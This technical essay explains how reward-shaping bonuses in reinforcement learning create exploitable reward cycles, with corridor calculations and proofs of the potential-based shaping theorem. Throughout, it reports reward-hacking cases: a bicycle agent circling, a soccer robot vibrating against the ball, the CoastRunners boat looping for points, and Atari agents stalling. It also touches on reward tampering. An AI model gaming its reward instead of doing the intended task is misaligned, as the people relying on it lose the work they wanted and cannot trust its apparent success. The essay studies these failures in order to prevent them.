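# Detecting exploitable reward cycles in environment graphs and shaping schemes

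## How reward bonuses create loops

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds bonuses for partial progress to the reward for finishing the task, and is intended to speed up learning. It often works, but its best-known failure is a loop in which the program can collect the same bonus repeatedly by going in a circle. Circling may then earn more reward than doing the task, in which case a program that learns well will end up circling. Such loops have an exact mathematical description, and in many settings an algorithm can either find one or prove that none exists.

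### States, rewards and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a 1999 paper of the same name, list its parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent (the program that chooses among them), the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Laud's (2004) *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds the probabilities of the starting states.

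The Markov assumption is that the current state contains all the information relevant to choosing the best next action. A bicycle's state, for example, has to include the rate of tilt as well as the angle, because the same angle requires different steering depending on whether the bicycle is falling or righting itself.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Following a policy produces a run of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

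U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return if it arrives after a delay of two steps, and about 1.2 after twenty. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's contribution, and the return is a plain sum that can grow without limit if the run never ends. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is an average because an action may lead to different states by chance. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance, so it has to find a good policy by acting and observing the results.

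Loops are easier to study if the MDP is drawn as a directed graph, called the environment graph. Each state is a node, and each possible transition is an arrow labeled with its reward. If transitions are deterministic, a run of the agent is a walk along the arrows, and its undiscounted return is the sum of the labels it passes. A positive reward cycle is a closed route whose labels add up to more than zero, so the agent ends in the state where it started but with a higher return.

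### Why designers add bonuses

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. A robot may be rewarded when the part is in the slot, and until then no action is rewarded. An agent with no prior knowledge must first reach the goal by chance, which can take very long. For example, an agent that starts with a wall behind it and steps forward or back at random needs n² steps on average to reach the far end of a corridor n steps long, or 10,000 steps for a corridor of 100.

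Real tasks are usually harder than corridors. Laud points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them, so twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million states. When the reward does come, the agent still has to work out which of its many earlier decisions deserve the credit. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem.

The remedy, and the word "shaping", come from animal training. In Laud's example, an animal must learn to press a lever for food. The trainer feeds it when it approaches the lever, rather than waiting for it to hit the lever by accident. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers from a closet. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

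In the dog example, the trainer changes the rewards as the dog improves, and stops rewarding it for going to the closet once it does so reliably. Parr doubts that anyone can practically keep adjusting a reward function like this for robots and algorithms, so the usual shaping bonus is a fixed formula. Under a fixed formula, the agent keeps earning the bonus for the first stage for as long as it repeats that stage. Similarly, a dog that got a biscuit every time it entered the closet would have good reason to walk in and out all day.

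In an MDP, shaping adds a second reward function F to the task's reward R(s, a, s′), which the agent receives for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent trains on R + F, and everything else stays the same. The designer hopes that the best policy for R + F is also a good policy for R alone, but this isn't guaranteed. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the learner settling on a policy that is optimal with the bonuses but poor at the original task. This can happen even when the learning algorithm works correctly, because the policy may be the true optimum of R + F, in which case a better algorithm would only find it sooner.

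### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The classic case is a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm built at the Niels Bohr Institute. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), published in a Danish physics magazine, describes the first half of the work, teaching the agent to balance. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the first and second derivatives of the tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over.

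This was enough for the agent to learn to balance without a bonus for partial progress, though it learned slowly. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres. Forty agents fell an average of about 500 times before they could stay up, and Randløv stopped the training once an agent had balanced for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had an agent learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. According to the passage that Klassen quotes from their paper, the bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They added that their reward function was rewarding this behaviour.

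To simplify, suppose the bonus is one point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Let the bicycle ride in a circle of radius r around a starting point at distance D from the goal, where D is larger than r. Its distance from the goal varies between D − r and D + r, so on each lap it earns 2r points for getting closer and loses none for moving away again. A circle of radius 50 metres therefore earns 100 points a lap. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once, and ten laps earn as much.

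Under the same assumption, a lap is 2πr metres long and earns the agent 2r points, so it earns 1/π points per metre (about a third of a point) whatever the radius. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer tight circles to wide ones. Riding straight to the goal earns it about three times as many points per metre, but only until it arrives.

Randløv and Alstrøm describe a bonus for approaching the goal, which can explain why the bicycle agent circles, because it has to move away from the goal before it can approach again. Retellings of the story vary. In Parr's slides, the bonus is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal would put its balance at risk. That failure is also plausible, but it explains the circles less directly, because the agent would earn the same balancing bonus by riding straight away from the goal as by circling.

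The other founding case is a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits the example to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that founded the theory of safe shaping. Parr tells the same story and explains that the robot never tries to score because the touches add up to more than the reward for scoring. The loop is about as short as a loop can be, since the robot only has to break contact with the ball and touch it again to earn another reward. Every touch earns the same amount, so the fastest back-and-forth earns the most per second, which would explain the vibration.

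In both cases the designer rewarded progress but didn't penalize the agent for undoing it. One agent earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing by moving away, and the other earned a bonus for touching the ball and lost nothing by letting go of it. Laud's account of animal shaping includes both a reward for moving closer to the lever and a penalty for standing still or moving away. The bicycle's bonus had only the reward. If the agent had lost as much for each metre it moved away from the goal as it earned for each metre it moved closer, a full lap would have earned it exactly zero.

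### A corridor with a loop in it

A smaller example has the same fault, and its rewards are easy to add up exactly. A corridor has four states, S0, S1, S2 and Goal. The agent starts at S0. It can always step forward, and from S1 and S2 it can also step back. Entering Goal ends the run. The task reward is 10 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else. To help the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step forward and leaves the reward for steps back at 0.

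| Step | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 → S1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S1 → S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 → Goal | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| S1 → S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 → S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going straight to the goal takes three steps, earns 1 + 1 + 11 = 13, and ends the run. Moving from S0 to S1 and back earns 1 every two steps, and the agent can repeat this forever. Without discounting, the looping agent's total reward reaches 13 on its 25th step and exceeds it on its 27th.

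Pacing between S1 and S2 also earns an average of half a point per step. So does any longer route that returns to its start, because every closed route in a corridor has as many steps back as forward.

Increasing the goal reward cannot fix the undiscounted corridor, though Parr mentions rescaling the rewards as a possible cure and calls it tricky in practice. If the goal reward rises from 10 to 1,000, the direct walk earns 1,003, but the pacing agent passes that total on step 2,007. The larger reward does not make the agent finish promptly either, because each extra round trip before the walk to the goal still adds 1 to the total. With the original rewards, a hundred round trips followed by a walk to the goal earn 113, and one more round trip would raise that to 114.

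A penalty for each step works better, if it is large enough. Klassen's slides show a similar chain in which every step has a penalty of 1, the goal gives a reward of 100 and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then nets 2 and a step back loses 1, so a round trip still gains 1 and the loop remains exploitable. With a bonus below 2, each round trip would lose reward. Whether a loop is exploitable therefore depends on the total reward around it, including bonuses, task rewards and penalties.

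The comparison also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Stepping forward gives a higher reward than stepping back in every state, so the agent goes straight to the goal, as the designer intended. When γ is close enough to 1, pacing back and forth gives the higher return. This is a problem because tasks with distant rewards are the ones that need both a high γ and shaping. Klassen's slides allow γ = 1 only where every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually, and an agent that paces forever never reaches one.

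A graph with four states and five arrows is small enough to check by eye, but reward schemes in real use are too large for that, and people keep building them. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robotics projects reward only final success, while others use denser rewards that are engineered by hand or learned from videos of people and large collections of robot demonstrations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to reward functions from earlier work on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them, though its checks cover much more than loops. A loop can also arise without a shaping bonus, as it did for the boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which was rewarded with an ordinary game score.

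This leaves two problems, which call for different tools. Someone designing a new scheme wants a way to write bonuses that guarantees no closed route can ever yield a positive net bonus, without having to inspect each route. Ng and colleagues supplied one such method, potential-based shaping, and traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that do not follow it. Someone who inherits a scheme has the harder job of finding out whether some closed route through the environment yields a positive net bonus, which route it is, and whether an agent would give up the task for it. The bonuses may be spread over dozens of terms that different people added at different times.

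## What makes a reward cycle exploitable

The corridor contains a positive reward cycle at every discount factor, but an agent that maximizes its return circles only at some of them. Whether it circles depends on the rewards, the discount factor, and when the run ends. Calling a loop "exploitable" could mean that its rewards sum to more than zero, that it gives a high reward per step, that circling it forever yields a higher return than finishing the task, or that it is worth circling until time runs out. A loop can have one of these properties without another, and small changes to the corridor are enough to produce such cases.

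### Total reward and reward per step

The trip from S0 to S2 and back earns twice as much reward as the trip from S0 to S1 and back, but takes twice as many steps. The two trips therefore have the same cycle mean, which is a cycle's total reward divided by its number of steps, so without discounting an agent gains nothing by preferring the longer trip.

Now suppose that entering Goal sends the agent back to S0 instead of ending the run. The walk to the goal is then a cycle too, with a total reward of 13 over three steps, a mean of 4.33 per step. Pacing between S0 and S1 is still a positive reward cycle, but it earns nearly four points less per step. Knox and Stone (2014) made this kind of change to simple tasks in which people give the rewards, and found that it reduced, and sometimes resolved, the problems caused by mostly positive rewards.

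When the goal does end the run, every positive reward cycle has a higher mean reward than finishing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as one that leads back to itself with a reward of 0, so an agent that has finished is also on a loop, with a mean of zero.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) also discounts the rewards within the lap, following Ng and colleagues in calling a cycle positive if its discounted sum is above zero. This definition agrees with the plain sum on the corridor but can differ elsewhere. If one step of a two-step loop earns 1 and the other loses 1, the plain sum is 0, while the discounted sum is 1 − γ starting from one state and −(1 − γ) starting from the other. The plain sum has the advantage of being the same wherever the lap starts.

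### When circling beats finishing

From S0, walking straight to the goal is worth 1 + γ + 11γ². Circling S0 and S1 forever is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²). The walk is worth more than circling at γ = 0.95 and much less at γ = 0.99.

| γ | Walk from S0 | Circle S0 and S1 | Gain from one lap at S2 | Cost of delaying the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.81 | 5.26 | 0.90 | 2.09 |
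| 0.95 | 11.88 | 10.26 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 12.77 | 50.25 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The last two columns show why the switch happens. At S2, the agent can enter Goal for 11 or make a lap to S1 and back. The lap earns 1 one step later, which has a discounted value of γ, but it delays the 11 by two steps, which reduces its value by 11(1 − γ²). If one lap is worth making, so is the next, because the agent returns to the same state with the same choice. Lapping forever has a value of γ/(1 − γ²), which reaches 11 at γ ≈ 0.956.

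S2 is the only state where the best action changes with γ. At S1, stepping forward earns 1 immediately, while stepping back earns nothing until the next step, so forward is better at any γ below 1. Above the threshold, the optimal agent's first two steps match the intended behaviour, taking it from S0 to S2, but it then moves back and forth between S2 and S1 instead of entering the goal. At γ = 0.99, this policy is worth 50.75 from S0, slightly more than circling between S0 and S1.

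The threshold is easier to remember as a number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that discounting is like assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. The expected number of remaining steps is then about 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At the threshold it is between 22 and 23, and at half a point per step, those steps are worth about 11 points.

More generally, a loop with cycle mean m is worth roughly m/(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the exact limit: (1 − γ) times the discounted value approaches the average reward per step. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, this product is 0.5025. A larger goal reward can therefore fix the discounted corridor, though it could not fix the undiscounted one. The reward for entering Goal must exceed 49.75 at γ = 0.99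 and about 500 at γ = 0.999. Because this threshold rises with γ, an engineer who later raises γ to help with distant rewards may make looping the better choice again.

The corridor's switch illustrates a general result. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", above which any optimal policy stays optimal for all γ closer to 1. In the corridor, this threshold is about 0.956. Researchers are still tightening the general bounds on it, for example in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026).

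Lowering γ does not always make an agent finish, though. For example, a path might have 30 steps that each cost 1, a reward of 100 on the last step, and the option of standing still at no cost. Walking the path is worth 70 without discounting but about −4.9 at γ = 0.9, where the agent does better by standing still. Standing still is a loop with a total reward of zero, so an agent can prefer a loop to the task even when the loop's total isn't positive.

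### Rewards from human trainers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) varied γ while holding the rewards fixed. It used 19 models of human reward, each learned from a person who had pressed one key to reward an agent and another to punish it. The task was mountain car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. At γ = 1, agents trained on any of the 19 models failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, which is the worst possible score. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the models. Knox and Stone watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, and each was going in circles. These agents also collected more predicted reward than the ones that did the task well.

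The people behind these models had been training agents with γ = 0, and might have given different rewards to an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained a simulated robot on a small grid, each with a preset γ. Success fell as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained a cycle with positive total reward, and the seven exceptions all came from people training at γ = 0.7 or above. All ten people who trained at γ = 0, the most successful group, had therefore created a positive reward cycle.

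I take this as good evidence that a positive cycle alone is a poor predictor of failure.

Setting γ to 0 also has a drawback, however. Knox and Stone point out that the rewards can then specify which action the agent should take in each state, but not a goal that the agent might find a better way to reach by itself.

Whether a reward cycle is exploitable also depends on the kind of learner. Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to reward or punish virtual dogs for single moves on the way to a house, and 36 of them created at least one positive reward cycle. At γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 people gave feedback that would have led a reward-maximizing dog to end up looping. They conclude that people use rewards mainly to signal which moves are correct. A learner that treated the same feedback as evidence about the intended route could infer that route and follow it.

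### Loops under a time limit

Most training runs have a step limit, which keeps the return from a loop finite but does not remove the incentive to circle. In the undiscounted corridor with a limit of 20 steps, pacing the whole time earns 10, which is less than the 13 for walking straight to Goal. But the agent can make eight round trips first and enter Goal on step 19, for a total of 21. With a limit of 100 steps, the best run makes 48 round trips, enters Goal on step 99 and earns 61.

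An agent like this completes the task every time, so its success rate would be perfect and only its completion time would reveal the loop. However, the agent needs to know how much time is left. The mountain-car agents had no clock in their state, and those that Knox and Stone watched looped until the limit without ever finishing.

The shortest loop of this kind is a single state in which the agent can stay. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards for agents that work through multi-step visual tasks. The cumulative reward counted every completed subgoal again at each later step, so an agent could keep collecting it while stalling. The incremental reward counted only changes in progress. Agents trained on the incremental reward fully completed 3.2 percentage points more of the tasks. This modest gap might come from clearer credit for individual actions rather than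 from less stalling.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends letting games run almost indefinitely and stopping an agent only after five minutes without reward. This limit handles agents that get stuck because of emulator bugs, but it would miss an agent in a positive reward cycle because each reward would reset the timer.

### The boat race

The boat race is a harder case, because nobody had added a bonus. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progressing around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the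 track, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

In OpenAI's first-hand account of CoastRunners, the points are the game's own score. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The targets do work like shaping, since they lie along the route and encourage progress, but there is no original reward whose optimal policy the points could have changed. A check limited to added bonuses would therefore miss the loop, because it is in the task reward itself.

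Learned rewards can create similar loops. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned function rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, and it stayed there indefinitely. Reaching the key ends the level, so the agent can do that only once, but it can keep collecting reward for getting close. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

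### When circling is the task

Some tasks require an agent to repeat a cycle. Suppose a patrol robot earns 1 point at each of four checkpoints that are ten steps apart. A full round earns 4 points in 40 steps, a cycle mean of 0.1. If the robot can also step off a checkpoint and back on for another point, it earns 1 point every two steps, a mean of 0.5. Both loops are positive reward cycles. The full round is an *intended cycle*, meaning that repeating it is part of the task. The short loop is exploitable because a robot that maximizes reward will repeat it instead of patrolling.

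Deciding which loop is good and which is bad requires a statement of the task separate from the rewards, such as "visit all four checkpoints at least once every 60 steps". The full round is also a positive cycle, so an algorithm that searched for positive cycles would still report it after the short loop was fixed.

Researchers sometimes write such statements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) turns them into a reward of 1 for each visit to certain states, with no discount for the time between visits, so that the agent tries to visit those states as often as possible. In this case the designer wants a positive cycle.

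A cycle is therefore exploitable if an optimizer prefers it to the intended task under a given discount factor and time limit. The corridor's loop is an unintended positive cycle, but it is not exploitable at γ = 0.95 because an optimal agent ignores it. Raising γ would make it exploitable.

### Reward hacking as a formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply the missing statement of the task as a second reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the proxy, the reward used in training, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

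J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the corridor, the true reward R₁ is the task reward alone, and the proxy reward R₂ also includes the bonus. At γ = 0.99, the straight walk has a true return of 9.80 and a proxy return of 12.77, while circling between S0 and S1 has a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 50.25. The pair is hackable because circling has the higher proxy return but the lower true return.

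At γ = 0.95, whether the true and proxy rewards form a hackable pair depends on which policies are in the set. A deterministic agent has only three possible behaviours: walking to the goal, pacing between S1 and S2, and pacing between S0 and S1. Their true returns are 9.03, 0 and 0, and their proxy returns are 11.88, 10.74 and 10.26, so the two rewards never rank any two behaviours in opposite orders. But an agent that turns back at S1 99 times out of 100 and otherwise continues to the goal has a true return of 0.85 and a proxy return of 10.41. It does better at the task than pacing between S1 and S2 but worse on the proxy, so including it in the set makes the reward pair hackable, even though walking straight to the goal is the best policy for the proxy.

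Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stationary policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. For finite sets of policies, they prove that less trivial unhackable pairs always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second result, which fails if the policies' discounted visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line.

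Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because training may pass through many imperfect policies, and nobody can predict which. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy sometimes reaches the goal, the optimal agent's behavior in the corridor counts as hacking at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95 it does not, because the agent takes the best route. This test seems closer to what a designer wants to know when deciding whether a loop is exploitable.

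Hackability covers every loop that raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, including the boat's loop if the true reward is for racing well. It does not cover an intended cycle on which the two rewards agree. It covers an agent that circles until just before the time limit only if the delay lowers the true return. If finishing on step 99 is worth as much as finishing on step 3, a designer who objects to the delay has to include promptness in R₁.

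### One-off exploits and tampering

Many hackable rewards involve no loop. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic therefore scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. The robot can gain from this mistake only once. Because a one-off exploit adds a fixed amount to the return, a large enough reward for the real task can outweigh it at any discount factor, if that reward doesn't arrive too late. The reward needed to outweigh a loop, however, grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

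Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example with a sensor or the memory that stores the score. The boat hit real targets and the game counted them correctly, so it did not tamper with its reward. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that the boundary between tampering and ordinary exploitation is imprecise, because a reward function can penalize tampering if the state records its effects.

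Cycle detection can find a broken sensor that reports success at every step only if the environment graph includes the sensor's state. The fault then appears as a loop with a high cycle mean. If the graph leaves the sensor out, its arrows are labeled with the rewards the designer specified rather than the ones the agent will receive, and no calculation on those labels will reveal the problem.

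## The potential-based shaping theorem

If the bicycle agent had lost a point for each metre it moved away from its goal, circling would have earned it nothing. Potential-based shaping generalizes this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with higher numbers for states that seem closer to success. At each step the agent receives the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

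F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other bonus does so in some environment.

### The two halves of the theorem

Take any states, actions and discount factor, and any shaping reward F. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the theorem in two halves:

- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under the task reward R.
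- **Necessity.** If no potential produces F, there are transition probabilities and a task reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

Klassen adds the converse of the first half, that any policy optimal under R is also optimal under R + F. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies.

The original theorem assumes a finite set of states. Without discounting, it also requires every policy to be certain to reach a terminal state, and the corridor does not meet this requirement.

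Two more conditions are easy to miss because they are built into the formula. The potential must depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, although later work extends the theorem to potentials that change over time. The γ in the bonus must also be the agent's own discount factor, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) points out.

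### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose a run visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ < 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. If γ = 1, the run ends in the terminal state, whose potential the designer can set to zero because subtracting a constant from every potential leaves every bonus unchanged. In both cases, the bonuses from a starting state s add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does.

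This holds for every run, so it also holds on average when actions have random outcomes. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from s by the same amount. For example, a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best return with the bonus also falls 0.3 short without it. R and R + F thus rank all policies identically, so they are an unhackable pair as defined in the previous section.

Klassen's slides give a second proof that uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped task.

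With infinitely many states, requiring the potential to be bounded rules out some potentials. On an endless line of states, for example, a potential can grow as fast as γᵀ shrinks. If an agent keeps moving outward, the first term then never becomes negligible, and the agent's total bonus can differ from −Φ(s).

### The corridor repaired

In the corridor, let Φ be 0 at S0, 1 at S1, 2 at S2 and 0 at Goal. The new bonuses are:

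| Step | Task reward | Old bonus | New bonus, γ = 1 | New bonus, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 → S1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| S1 → S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| S2 → Goal | 10 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| S1 → S0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| S2 → S1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.01 |

Without discounting, the walk to the goal earns 1 + 1 + 8 = 10, the same as the task reward alone, and every round trip earns zero. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, but the bonuses still cancel. However long the agent paces, its bonuses from S0 sum to the potential of its current state, which is at most 2.

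At γ = 0.99 the walk has a return of 9.80, again the same as without a bonus. An agent that paces forever between S0 and S1 gets zero. An agent that walks to S2 and then paces forever between S2 and S1 also gets zero, because it collects bonuses worth 1.96 on the way to S2 and loses 1.96 in total while pacing. Under the old bonus, the same behaviour had a return of 50.75.

The bonus of −2 for entering Goal cancels the 2 points the agent collected on the way, so finishing has the same net value as before, even though the bonus looks like a penalty for success. Terminal states need a potential of zero because the run ends there and no later step can cancel a nonzero potential. This applies to Goal even though a designer might prefer to give it the highest potential.

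Klassen's slides apply the same repair to their chain, which has a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 3 for moving forward. The potential rises by 3 with each state, so a step back now loses 3 points in addition to the step penalty. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

### Why any other bonus fails somewhere

Necessity is harder to prove. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves it for γ below 1. It shows that a bonus F must be potential-based if it preserves the set of optimal policies for every task reward and every choice of transition probabilities.

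If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. Because F preserves the set of optimal policies, every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward.

Now take two endless routes from the same state s, and an environment where the agent can follow either with certainty. Every action is optimal under F, so both routes are optimal and have the same discounted total. This total depends only on s, so we can write it as −Φ(s).

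Any route from s begins with a step to some s′ and continues from there. Its total is the reward for that step plus the discounted total from s′:

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging this equation gives the shaping formula, so F is potential-based.

The argument shows that any other bonus changes the set of optimal policies in at least one case. Adding a small task reward gives the theorem's stronger conclusion, that no policy optimal without the bonus remains optimal with it. Suppose that with F as the only reward, some action b in a state s is worth δ less than the best action. Let the task reward be slightly less than (1 − γ)δ each time the agent takes b in s, and zero otherwise. Without F, every optimal policy takes b in s, because no other action earns anything. With F, the discounted task rewards total less than δ even if the agent receives one at every step, so every optimal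 policy avoids b in s.

Ng and colleagues' version allows transitions between any two states, although designers usually know that some are impossible. Jenner and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that if the agent might move from a state to either of two others, a different action is available for each. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where its walls are, is therefore still restricted to potential-based shaping.

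A designer who knows the environment exactly has more shaping rewards to choose from. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set. For example, the corridor's old bonus is not potential-based, yet at γ = 0.95 the optimal agent walks straight to the goal.

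The theorem alone therefore cannot establish that a bonus does harm in a particular environment, where the rewards for looping and for reaching the goal may be close. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation with a limited view, calculates the value of a naive, non-potential bonus to an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each lap takes six actions, including the turns. At γ = 0.99, repeating the lap forever is worth about 2.0, the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

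### Zero-sum cycles without discounting

Parr motivates the theorem with a simpler rule for the undiscounted case, that the bonuses around every closed route should sum to zero. If every state in the environment graph can reach every other, then at γ = 1, F is potential-based if and only if it sums to zero around every directed cycle.

One direction of the theorem follows from the cancellation above. The agent enters and leaves each state of a cycle once, so each potential is added once and subtracted once.

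For the other direction, suppose that every cycle sums to zero, and choose any state h as a reference point. Let P and Q be two paths from h to a state s, and let B be a path from s back to h. P followed by B is a closed route, which splits into one or more cycles that each sum to zero, so the whole route sums to zero. The same argument applies to Q followed by B. The sums of P and Q both equal minus the sum of B, so they are equal to each other.

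Define Φ(s) as the sum of the bonuses along any path from h to s. Adding the arrow from s to s′ to such a path gives a path to s′, so Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, a, s′). The bonus for every arrow is therefore the potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves.

The proof assumes that the agent can return to h. Suppose an agent can go from A to B through either X or Y but can never return. The graph has no cycles to check, yet a bonus of 1 for the route through X and 2 for the route through Y cannot come from a potential, and it may lead the agent to take the worse route. The corridor has a similar problem because no arrow leads out of Goal. The zero-sum rule covers only the moves among S0, S1 and S2, so the designer has to check the bonus for entering Goal separately.

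Requiring every cycle's bonuses to sum to zero is stricter than necessary to rule out profitable loops. It is enough that no cycle has a positive sum, and a potential can certify this too. However, negative sums could stop a patrol robot from making rounds that are part of its task.

### What discounting changes

With γ below 1, a bonus can be potential-based even though its cycles have positive sums. The clearest case is a lone cycle, where each state has a single arrow to the next. Let r₀, r₁, …, r_{L−1} be any rewards on its L arrows, and give the first state the potential

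Φ(s₀) = −(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{L−1}r_{L−1}) / (1 − γ^L)

The potential of each other state is defined by the same sum, started at that state. These potentials reproduce every reward on the cycle, whatever the rewards are. Each potential is the negative of the value of going around the cycle forever from its state.

For example, if the corridor consisted only of S0 and S1, potentials of about −50.25 and −49.75 at γ = 0.99 would give exactly the old bonuses: 1 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back. The agent would collect a point on every lap, but this would do no harm because it has nothing else to do.

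Adding S2 gives the agent a choice at S1. Starting from S1, pacing to S0 and back forever is worth 49.75, while pacing to S2 and back is worth 50.25. No single value of Φ(S1) can match both, so the bonus is no longer potential-based.

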